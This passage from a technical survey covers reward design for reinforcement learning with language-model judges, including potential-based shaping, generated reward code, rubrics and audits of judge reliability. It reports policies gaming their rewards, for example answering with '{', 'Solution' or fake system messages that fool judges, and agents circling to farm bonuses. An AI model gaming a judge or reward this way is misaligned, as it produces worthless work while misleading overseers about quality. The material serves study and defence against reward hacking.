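| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Policies trained on either kind of feedback wrote longer answers, which may have swayed the evaluators, but the policies still beat the starting model after a correction for length. Adding AI labels to human labels gave no improvement over human labels alone.

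A distilled reward model can become outdated during training because it learns from answers that the untrained policy wrote, and the policy's answers then change. Lee and colleagues tested having the labelling model score every new answer during training instead. On summaries, evaluators preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time to one trained on a reward model distilled from a labeller of the same size. Distillation saved calls to the labelling model in that experiment but produced a worse policy. ONI avoids some of this problem by continuously labelling what the agent is currently doing.

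### Score differences used as a potential

Using a score for each state directly as the reward is risky, because an agent can collect it again and again. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and gave it a bonus for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, earning the bonus on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be any estimate of how promising state $s$ is. Keep the true reward and add

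$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The cyclist now gains when moving towards the goal but pays when moving away. Over a whole rollout, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

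If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, this leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The expected return becomes

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, however bad the estimate $\Phi$ is. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

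Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives an intuition for the result. For algorithms that keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, adding the potential-based reward has the same effect on learning as using the potential to set the initial estimates. A potential taken from a language model therefore works like a first guess, which experience can correct.

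Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, applied score differences to language-model rankings. They showed a model two consecutive states and asked whether the transition was a good one. They trained a score $\sigma$ on the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss and rewarded the agent with

$$r(s_t) = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1}).$$

Part of the appeal of this method is that the reward shrinks as the model's answers become less consistent. Suppose the researchers repeat the same question and the model picks the later state in a fraction $c$ of its answers. For that pair alone, the loss is smallest when the score difference is $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. That is 2.2 when $c = 0.9$, 0.41 when $c = 0.6$, and 0, meaning no reward, when the answers split evenly.

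The tests included small grid worlds in which the agent must fetch keys and open doors. With one locked door, GPT-4 ranked 98% of pairs correctly, Llama-3 70B 89%, Mixtral 65% and Llama-3 8B 54%. Agents trained on score differences from the two stronger models learned at least as well as agents trained on the hand-written reward, and in most cases better than agents that received the score itself. When the two weaker models gave only one answer per pair, no method learned the tasks with doors.

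Repeating the question helped in a simulation with two doors and labels that were 60% accurate. Agents earned nothing with one answer per pair but came close to the best possible return with ten. Ten independent answers at that accuracy have a correct majority 63% of the time, a tie 20% and a wrong majority 17%. But Lin and colleagues had made the errors random. A real model may give the same wrong answer ten times, and the method would treat this as confidence and give a large wrong reward. Five answers from the real Mixtral beat one in all four environments they tried, but they had picked Mixtral because its answers were the most inconsistent, which is where repetition should help most. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) extended the approach to teams, asking the model to rank states from each agent's point of view to divide the credit.

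Ng's guarantee doesn't cover this method, despite the similar formula, because Lin and colleagues left out $\gamma$ and used the score difference as the task reward instead of adding it to a true one. If they had followed the theorem exactly but with no true reward, every policy would have earned the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, leaving the agent nothing to learn. Their agents can learn because the final state keeps its score, so the undiscounted total is $\sigma(s_T) - \sigma(s_0)$. This favours ending in whichever state the language model ranks highest, even if that ranking is wrong.

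Müller and Kudenko (2026) make the same criticism in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, and their own method satisfies the theorem's conditions. Their simulated robot arms earned a true reward of 1 for each step in which an object was in its goal position, and the potential came from a model that compared pictures of the scene. In one door-opening experiment, they replaced that model with an artificial labeller that was always wrong, and the agents still learned the task. They also tested RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as the reward. They added the true reward to that score to make the comparison fair, but RL-VLM-F still interfered with learning in three of the five tasks in their main comparison.

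The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that it will be found quickly, and labels with near-chance accuracy sped up learning only slightly. The theorem also requires a true reward. Potentials therefore suit tasks in which success is rare but easy to check, and don't help when the language model has to define success. Developers of language-model agents can use them in principle. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which presents a method for training a controller for such agents, proves the same result for runs of fixed length, but its experiments set the potential to zero and reward only the quality of the finished task.

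### Goals and pictures scored by similarity

A language model can also suggest things worth doing and leave the checking to a cheaper calculation. Du, Watkins and colleagues introduced this method, called ELLM, in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023). Codex, an OpenAI model, suggested goals for an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. An embedding model turned each goal $g$ and a caption $c$ of what the agent had just done into lists of numbers, $e(g)$ and $e(c)$, that represent their meaning. In simplified form, the reward is the best match:

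$$r = \max_{g} \cos\big(e(c), e(g)\big), \qquad \cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Of the suggested goals, 64.9% made sense in the situation and were achievable, and the agents explored the game more widely as a result. About 5% were impossible under the game's rules, but these should do little harm because an agent can't collect a reward for something it can't do. Achievable but pointless goals are a bigger problem.

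ELLM calls the language model at every observation, so Zheng and colleagues could not run it unmodified on NetHack. They built a faster variant that compared each message with a fixed goal by adding up word vectors. It performed almost as well as Motif and ONI on the standard tasks. But when they gave it two opposite goals, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold, the two resulting agents behaved almost identically. Both goals mention gold and monsters, and a sum of word vectors hardly depends on which of them comes after "never". ONI produced clearly different agents from the same two goals. A better text embedding might have fixed this, but the one Zheng and colleagues tried cut training speed from 28,000 frames per second to 1,400.

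A reward can also be computed from pictures of the environment, without writing captions for them or exposing the environment's internal state. Models such as CLIP learn from captioned images to embed pictures and text in the same space, so the reward for a state can be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its picture and of a sentence describing the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed this in 2023 in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. The sentence needs embedding only once, and each frame needs one pass through the image encoder.

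Müller and Kudenko describe these similarity rewards as very noisy and often poorly aligned with the intended task, and some developers have had to fine-tune the image model for each task. Müller and Kudenko also summarise a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues, in which similarity rewards matched the true objective badly, reward code did better, and reward models trained on comparisons made by an AI worked best. Those reward models were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

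Later work mostly replaced the similarity score with a larger model that compares two pictures and picks the one closer to the goal. This isn't reliable either, at least with small models. Müller and Kudenko collected 10,000 such judgements for each of seven tasks and found accuracies from 48% for opening a drawer to 75% for opening a microwave. Always choosing the picture in the same position would give 49.5%. In a window-opening task, the model chose the second picture 94% of the time, whichever picture that was. Some errors are unavoidable with a single fixed camera, because the picture may not show whether the gripper is holding the handle.

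### Reward code

Instead of judging behaviour, a language model can write the program that judges it. The best-known early systems are Eureka and Text2Reward, both from 2023, and Auto MC-Reward (2024), which was built for Minecraft. The model receives a description $D$ of the task and of the available variables, and writes a function $f$ that turns each step into a number. The developer trains an agent on that function, measures the results $m$, and asks for a revision:

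$$f_{k+1} = \text{LLM}(D, f_k, m_k, d_k)$$

Here $d_k$ is an optional diagnosis of what went wrong. The finished function needs no further model calls, and a person can read it. Eureka tested hundreds of candidate functions in parallel simulations.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, used only one to four calls per function. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for small grid worlds, and automatic checks on short training runs supplied the diagnosis. A function that earned a high reward with little success, for example, triggered a warning. Average success rates over ten runs were:

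| Task | No added reward | First version | Revised version | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Search a corridor for a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find a goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the lava and four-room tasks, the agent did better without help. Results from the first versions also varied widely between runs. In the key-and-door task, the standard deviation was 47 percentage points, so a function tended either to work or to fail completely.

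One recurring fault was what Wang, Tang and colleagues call reward flooding. A function for the key-and-door task gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. Finishing the task gave at most 1, so 50 steps forward earned as much as success, and the agent walked in circles and finished only about 5% of the time. This is the bicycle problem again, and a potential-based reward would have prevented it, but the generated functions didn't have to take that form. Other functions had errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Including complete documentation in the prompt eliminated the errors of this type that automatic checks could detect.

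It isn't clear that testing and revising accounts for most of the success. When the model saw only the measured results and was asked for a better function, success was 68.6% in the key-and-door task and 11.5% in the corridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, but no diagnosis of the current function, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter comparison, the model also had the full documentation and the list when it wrote the first version. None of the six differences between first and revised versions, across two tasks and three models including Claude Opus 5, was then statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A search that used the same four calls on a population of candidate functions was also competitive. For tasks like these, a good first prompt may matter more than the debugging.

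Code can only use variables the environment exposes, such as the agent's position or whether it carries a key, so code can't replace a judge for qualities such as politeness.

### Rubrics for open-ended answers

Rubrics keep the language model as judge but divide its task into smaller questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues set out the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Each prompt $x$ comes with its own list of $k$ criteria. The judge decides whether the answer $\hat y$ meets criterion $j$, which gives $c_j = 1$ or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

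$$r(x, \hat y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, \hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Suppose a parent writes that a child has swallowed a button battery. A rubric might give 5 points for telling the parent to go to an emergency department immediately, 3 for warning against inducing vomiting, 1 for asking when it happened and 1 for plain language. An answer that does everything except send the child to hospital still earns 5 of the 10 points, or a reward of 0.5. The score is easier to inspect than a single mark out of ten, but someone has to choose the weights, and a weighted sum lets minor strengths make up for a dangerous omission.

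If the rubric has a single criterion that compares the answer with a known solution, the formula reduces to an ordinary right-or-wrong check. Gunjal and colleagues therefore treat training with rubrics as a generalisation of training on problems with checkable answers. Rubrics can also supplement answer checks, for example by penalising a faulty reasoning step when the final answer is correct and would pass the check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes one study that used answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that the mixture beat either alone.

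Lambert traces rubric rewards to the judging systems that developers originally built to replace human preference labels. Rubric rewards have since appeared in published model reports, such as the one on the research agent Step-DeepResearch.

Using a rubric doesn't reduce the number of judge calls. If GRPO samples eight answers to a question and the judge checks four criteria separately, the question takes 32 calls, or eight if the judge checks all the criteria at once. The rubric also has to cover what matters, because training doesn't reward qualities it leaves out. And since the judge reads the policy's own text, the policy can learn to write text that scores well without giving better answers.

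The six forms compare as follows.

| Form of reward | What it needs | Calls to the model | What it is exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons distilled into a small model | Captions of what happened, or pairs of answers | 500,000 pairs before training in Motif; about 810,000 messages during training in ONI | A reward model that goes stale; a taste for long messages; loopholes in any other reward added to it |
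| Score differences as a potential | A true reward, plus a score for each state | Thousands of pairs, times the number of repeated questions | Slow learning when labels are poor; no guarantee if the difference replaces the true reward |
| Suggested goals | Captions, and an embedding that can tell the goals apart | Up to one per observation | Achievable but pointless goals; missed negations |
| Image-text similarity | A picture of each state in which success is visible | One image encoding per frame | Heavy noise; details that the camera doesn't show |
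| Reward code | Named variables for everything that matters, and repeated training runs | One to four per function for Wang, Tang and colleagues; hundreds of candidates in Eureka | Bonuses the agent can collect forever; misread variables |
| Rubrics | A weighted list of criteria for each prompt | One per answer, or one per criterion per answer | Missing or badly weighted criteria; answers written to please the judge |

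## Testing the judge before training begins

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of answers and report how often its verdicts match trusted labels. This agreement rate is a fair guide to how the judge will perform during training only if its mistakes don't depend on what the answers contain. If one kind of worthless answer reliably passes, training can make the policy produce mostly that kind, even if it was too rare to appear in the test.

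### Errors unrelated to content

Suppose the policy succeeds with probability $p$. The judge accepts a share $t$ of good outputs (its true-positive rate), and its false-positive rate is $f$. If acceptance depends only on whether an output is good or bad, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R] = tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p.$$

Every output receives at least $f$ on average, and GRPO removes this shared amount when it subtracts the group's average. The remaining difference between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers is $t - f$, known as Youden's index or $J$. With $t = 0.95$, $f = 0.10$ and a policy that solves 16.6% of its problems, the average reward is 0.24 and the difference is 0.85, compared with 1 under a perfect judge. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the difference is about 1.99, compared with 2.69 under a perfect judge, so the signal is weaker but still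 favors correct answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect over a whole run. Let $b$ be the share of bad outputs, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. In their simplified model of GRPO, $b$ changes at the rate

$$\dot b = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2.$$

If $J$ is positive, bad outputs eventually disappear, and noise only slows the process. Training with a judge at $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. At $J = 0$ nothing improves, and below zero the policy gets worse. Rad and colleagues then used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. As their theory predicts, the model improved when $J$ was above zero and got worse when it was below.

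When the training budget is fixed, slower learning can lower the final score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports that clean rewards led to a final score of 20.8 in Rad and colleagues' experiment. At $J = 0.3$, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Noise also affects some models more than others. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though $J$ was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

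The effect of a judge's errors also depends on which verdicts are wrong together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on short programming problems and sometimes flipped every verdict in a group of rollouts. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability $\epsilon$, the average advantage is $(1 - 2\epsilon)A$, where $A$ is the advantage without flips. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the trained model scored within one percentage point of a model trained without flips, although the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three points. Flipping the verdicts on individual rollouts at random seemed to do more damage than flipping whole groups at the same rate, but only a few runs support that comparison.

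Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so there was no lasting flaw to exploit. They also tried real language models as judges, with one run each. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a peak score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 obtained by running the tests. Training with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704, after which the policy's real performance fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs.

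### One worthless pattern

Suppose that the judge in the arithmetic above also accepts one worthless pattern, such as a bare claim that the answer is correct, 90% of the time. Honest attempts still earn 0.24 on average, while the pattern earns 0.90. If the policy uses the pattern in a share $x$ of its outputs, the average reward is

$$0.24(1-x) + 0.90x = 0.24 + 0.66x.$$

This keeps rising until the policy produces only the pattern and its true reward is zero. Honest solutions would earn as much reward as the pattern only if the policy solved 94% of its problems. But if the pattern makes up one in a thousand outputs at the start, it lowers the judge's measured accuracy from about 90.8% by less than 0.1 percentage points.

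*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding known flaws to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors only delayed learning. So did a flaw that rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the policy learned to avoid that format. Flaws that accepted wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker passed any answer close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, and learning stalled.

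Two other versions passed any output that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of mostly sound working, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the policy had learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, instead of the working that led to correct answers.

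The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, a judge that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while a judge that accepted them on both sides had a strictly higher error rate but caused only a plateau. For the word triggers, the damage tracked the extra reward an answer got for using the trigger, multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

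### Probing real judges

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw of this kind in a real judge when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them, even though its prompt included the question and the correct answer and it only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched.

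Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such strings on a range of judges, using problems from five benchmarks. Four strings were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." None of the strings contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table shows the results alongside each judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

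| Judge | Agreement with people | Average false-positive rate | Worst string and benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier (trained to check answers) | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Master-RM-7B (trained to resist these strings) | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

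Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. The agreement test didn't reveal this weakness because it used ordinary attempts at the problems, which rarely consist of only a colon.

Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had lower false-positive rates than those with 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts cut the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt worked better on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-72B, it reduced the rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero, but on general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

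To build the Master-RM judges, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence from each of 20,000 worked solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The fragments included none of the ten test strings, so the judges' resistance carried over to strings they had not trained on.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with rule-based checkers, programs that test whether two mathematical answers match. When the checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more as the policy got stronger. The researchers therefore had a language model re-examine only the rejected answers. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter judge doing this, the trained policy's average benchmark score rose from 55.0 to 57.3.

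They then fine-tuned that judge to make it more accurate. Among the answers it had to re-examine, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones instead of 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But training against it went worse. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while scores from GPT-4o, which served as the gold check, fell steeply. The policy was answering with a single "{" or with long gibberish. Even the policy's best checkpoint scored only 55.6.

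Huang and colleagues then tested a range of judges with 13 kinds of worthless answer on 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge did badly, as expected. But the off-the-shelf version also accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, even though the policy had never exploited it in training. The false-positive rate alone therefore couldn't explain why only the fine-tuned judge failed in training.

### Adding the policy to the calculation

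Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain the difference by counting how often the policy produces each pattern. Training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded copies to expect in one training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, and propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern. Their runs used 32 problems per step with eight attempts each, so $N$ was 256.

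Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, taken from Huang and colleagues' probes and Zhao and colleagues' strings. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced any of them, so they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of these with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. The policy's propensity to produce a pattern therefore didn't depend on how easily the pattern fooled a judge, so the researchers could separate the two factors.

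The 36 main runs used seven judges. The 24 core runs covered every combination of four judges, two sets of problems and three versions of the policy. Another nine runs tested the remaining three judges on hard problems, and three were controls without seeding. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

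Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to take off. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six, and the one with the highest propensity in two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in any main run.

Six further runs show why both factors matter. Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns in each run, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors would give different predictions. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. The results of three of these runs, each with a different pair of patterns, are below.

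| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | First exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that an advanced algorithm confirmed the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |
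| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |

The first row's exposure is $256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.33$, so the policy would produce a little over three rewarded copies per step on average. The other pattern in that pair fooled the judge at a higher rate when it appeared, but it appeared less than a third as often. In the second pair, the fake system message was the more common pattern but usually failed.

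Exposure can also be used to estimate when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, it began near the step given by 280 divided by the exposure, which is about step 84 for the first row. In the six two-pattern runs, it began somewhat earlier than this formula predicts, but always within the range Lyu and colleagues had recorded beforehand.

Lyu and colleagues used AUROC to compare predictors of whether a pattern gets exploited at all. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the core runs, exposure had an AUROC of 0.974, the false-positive rate alone 0.937, and propensity alone 0.847. The false-positive rate is therefore a good predictor of whether a pattern will be exploited, and exposure is mainly useful for predicting which pattern will be exploited first.

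The judge's ordinary accuracy scored 0.379 as a predictor, worse than guessing. Four core judges are too few to show that accuracy is harmful in general, and the most accurate of them, xVerify, never accepted any pattern on more than 0.4% of problems. But the four also include the pair that puzzled Huang and colleagues, a fine-tuned judge and an off-the-shelf one. The fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate but accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and policies exploited it on hard problems in all three versions. The off-the-shelf judge was 93.3% accurate and accepted "{" on 13%. Its highest exposure passed 1.92 only in the one version where the policy exploited it.

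Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first loophole. In the last pair in the table, "Thought process:" took off ten steps after "{" and had replaced "{" by the end of the run. Once most of a group consists of "{", the group's average reward approaches 69%, so a pattern that the judge accepts 86% of the time still earns more than the average. Blocking a single loophole also achieves little. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two main runs with a rule blocking the first exploited pattern, another pattern took off only 10 or 20 steps later than the original.

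### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained on a hard set of problems, where the policy succeeded in 16.6% of attempts before fine-tuning, and an easy set, where it succeeded in 76.1%. Every case of exploitation came from the hard set, although some patterns in the easy set had exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO's normalisation explains much of this. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$ of the responses, each accepted response gets an advantage of

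$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If the exploit is the only one of eight responses that the judge accepts, $q = 1/8$ and its advantage is 2.47. If the judge accepts the exploit and six others, its advantage is 0.35. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, which gives advantages of about 1.8 and 0.7. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much weight in the policy update on hard problems as on easy ones.

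Rejected copies also count, because they push the pattern back down. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. Its expected advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{false-positive rate} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this quantity is 0.98 when $q = 0.21$ but −0.06 when $q = 0.64$, so training would make the pattern more common on hard problems and slowly remove it on easy ones. Multiplying the quantity by propensity predicts slightly better than exposure does, with an AUROC of 0.993 on the core runs. The two sets of problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.

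### What the seeding leaves open

These results come from one small policy, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A bigger limitation is that the patterns were seeded, replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs and less than 4% in the two-pattern runs. Of 174,760 responses from the original policy, only 19 matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times less than that of any pattern that took off first in its run. The three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation.

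Policies can find and exploit loopholes without seeding, as those trained by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues did. Nobody has yet shown that measuring exposure before training would have predicted those cases. The method also needs a list of patterns to look for, and a stronger policy may use one that isn't on the list.

Newer judges accept fewer of the known patterns, but they may still accept some. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, rejected almost everything Lyu and colleagues tried except "{", which it accepted on 84.7% of problems. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only two of the strings, each on at most 1.5% of problems.

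### Forecasting from small runs

The rest of the training recipe also affects when exploitation starts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied programming tasks with known loopholes, such as letting the policy write the function that tests its own code. They tried to forecast the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack the reward. A higher hacking rate before training did not always mean that training reached this step earlier. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected the timing.

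Their simulator doesn't model the network itself. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities $S_t$ of three kinds of output: correct, hacking and other. It draws a batch of outputs $B_t$ from these probabilities and updates them by

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, while $\beta$ adds new tendencies, including some that spread from one problem to another. Deng and colleagues fitted both terms to real training runs and then repeated the simulation many times to get a range of starting steps.

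Ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model were enough to forecast the median start for eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The forecasts were off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual starts was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe as the forecast gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method saves compute when a developer wants to compare more than a few recipes.

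Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which delayed the start of hacking in real training by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. Starting with easy problems tended to make hacking start earlier. They suggest this is because the hard problems are left for later, when correct answers are rare and compete less with the exploit. This explanation fits Lyu and colleagues' results. But the simulator has to learn from runs in which hacking occurs and a detector can recognise it, and Deng and colleagues haven't tested it on language-model judges.

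### An audit in order

Together, these experiments suggest the following sequence.

1. Fix the judge's whole configuration, including the prompt, the sampling settings and the code that extracts the answer. Published rates don't carry over to a new prompt. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 24% of mathematics problems in Zhao and colleagues' test and on 86% in Lyu and colleagues', even though the second prompt left out the question.

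2. Sample answers from the policy that will actually be trained, on the problems it will train on, and label them with a gold check. Calculate $t$ and $f$ separately for hard and easy problems. Answers from another model can mislead: Gupta and Joshi describe a judge whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

3. List worthless patterns. The published strings are a start, but the wrong answers that the judge accepted in step 2 are more relevant because they come from the policy itself.

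4. Run each exact string past the judge on several hundred problems. Averages over a family of similar strings aren't good enough, since Lyu and colleagues found individual strings that differed from their family's average by up to 67 percentage points. If the judge accepts a string on none of 471 problems, its false-positive rate is probably below 0.7%.

5. Measure how often the starting policy produces each pattern. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses. A pattern absent from all of them has a propensity below 0.075%, with 95% confidence, and therefore an exposure of at most 0.19 at 256 responses per step. With 4,096 responses per step the same bound is about 3, so larger runs need larger samples.

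6. Multiply the two rates and rank the patterns. Then compare each false-positive rate with the judge's acceptance rate on hard problems, because a pattern below that rate should die out. The threshold of 1.92 belongs to one experimental set-up and isn't a safety limit for others.

7. Repair the judge and repeat steps 4 to 6 for all the patterns, not just the top one. Where rules can check an answer, Huang and colleagues recommend using them first. For the remaining answers, they prefer a judge that gives its verdict directly, without writing out its reasoning. One such judge, xVerify-3B, accepted about 1% or less of the main types of worthless answer, and its rewards stayed close to the gold check throughout training. Adding more judges may help less than expected, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent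 votes.

8. Keep the gold check and the pattern detectors for use during the run, and measure propensity again at intervals. A pattern that was too rare to matter at the start may become common as the policy changes.

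## How training exploits the judge, and what reduces it

An audit can only test a judge on the policy as it stands before training. Gao and colleagues charted what happens afterwards in their 2022 experiments, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold check. The proxies trained to imitate it had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$ as the policy's distance from its starting point, the gold score followed

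$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1/3$, the peak is at 7.4 and the gains are gone by 20.1. Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$, which moves the peak outwards. Lowering $\beta$ to 1/4 in this example moves it to 20.1. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but gave no explicit formula for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes.

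Random scoring errors would not normally cause such a fall. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed. The expected true reward of an output with proxy score $\hat x$ is then

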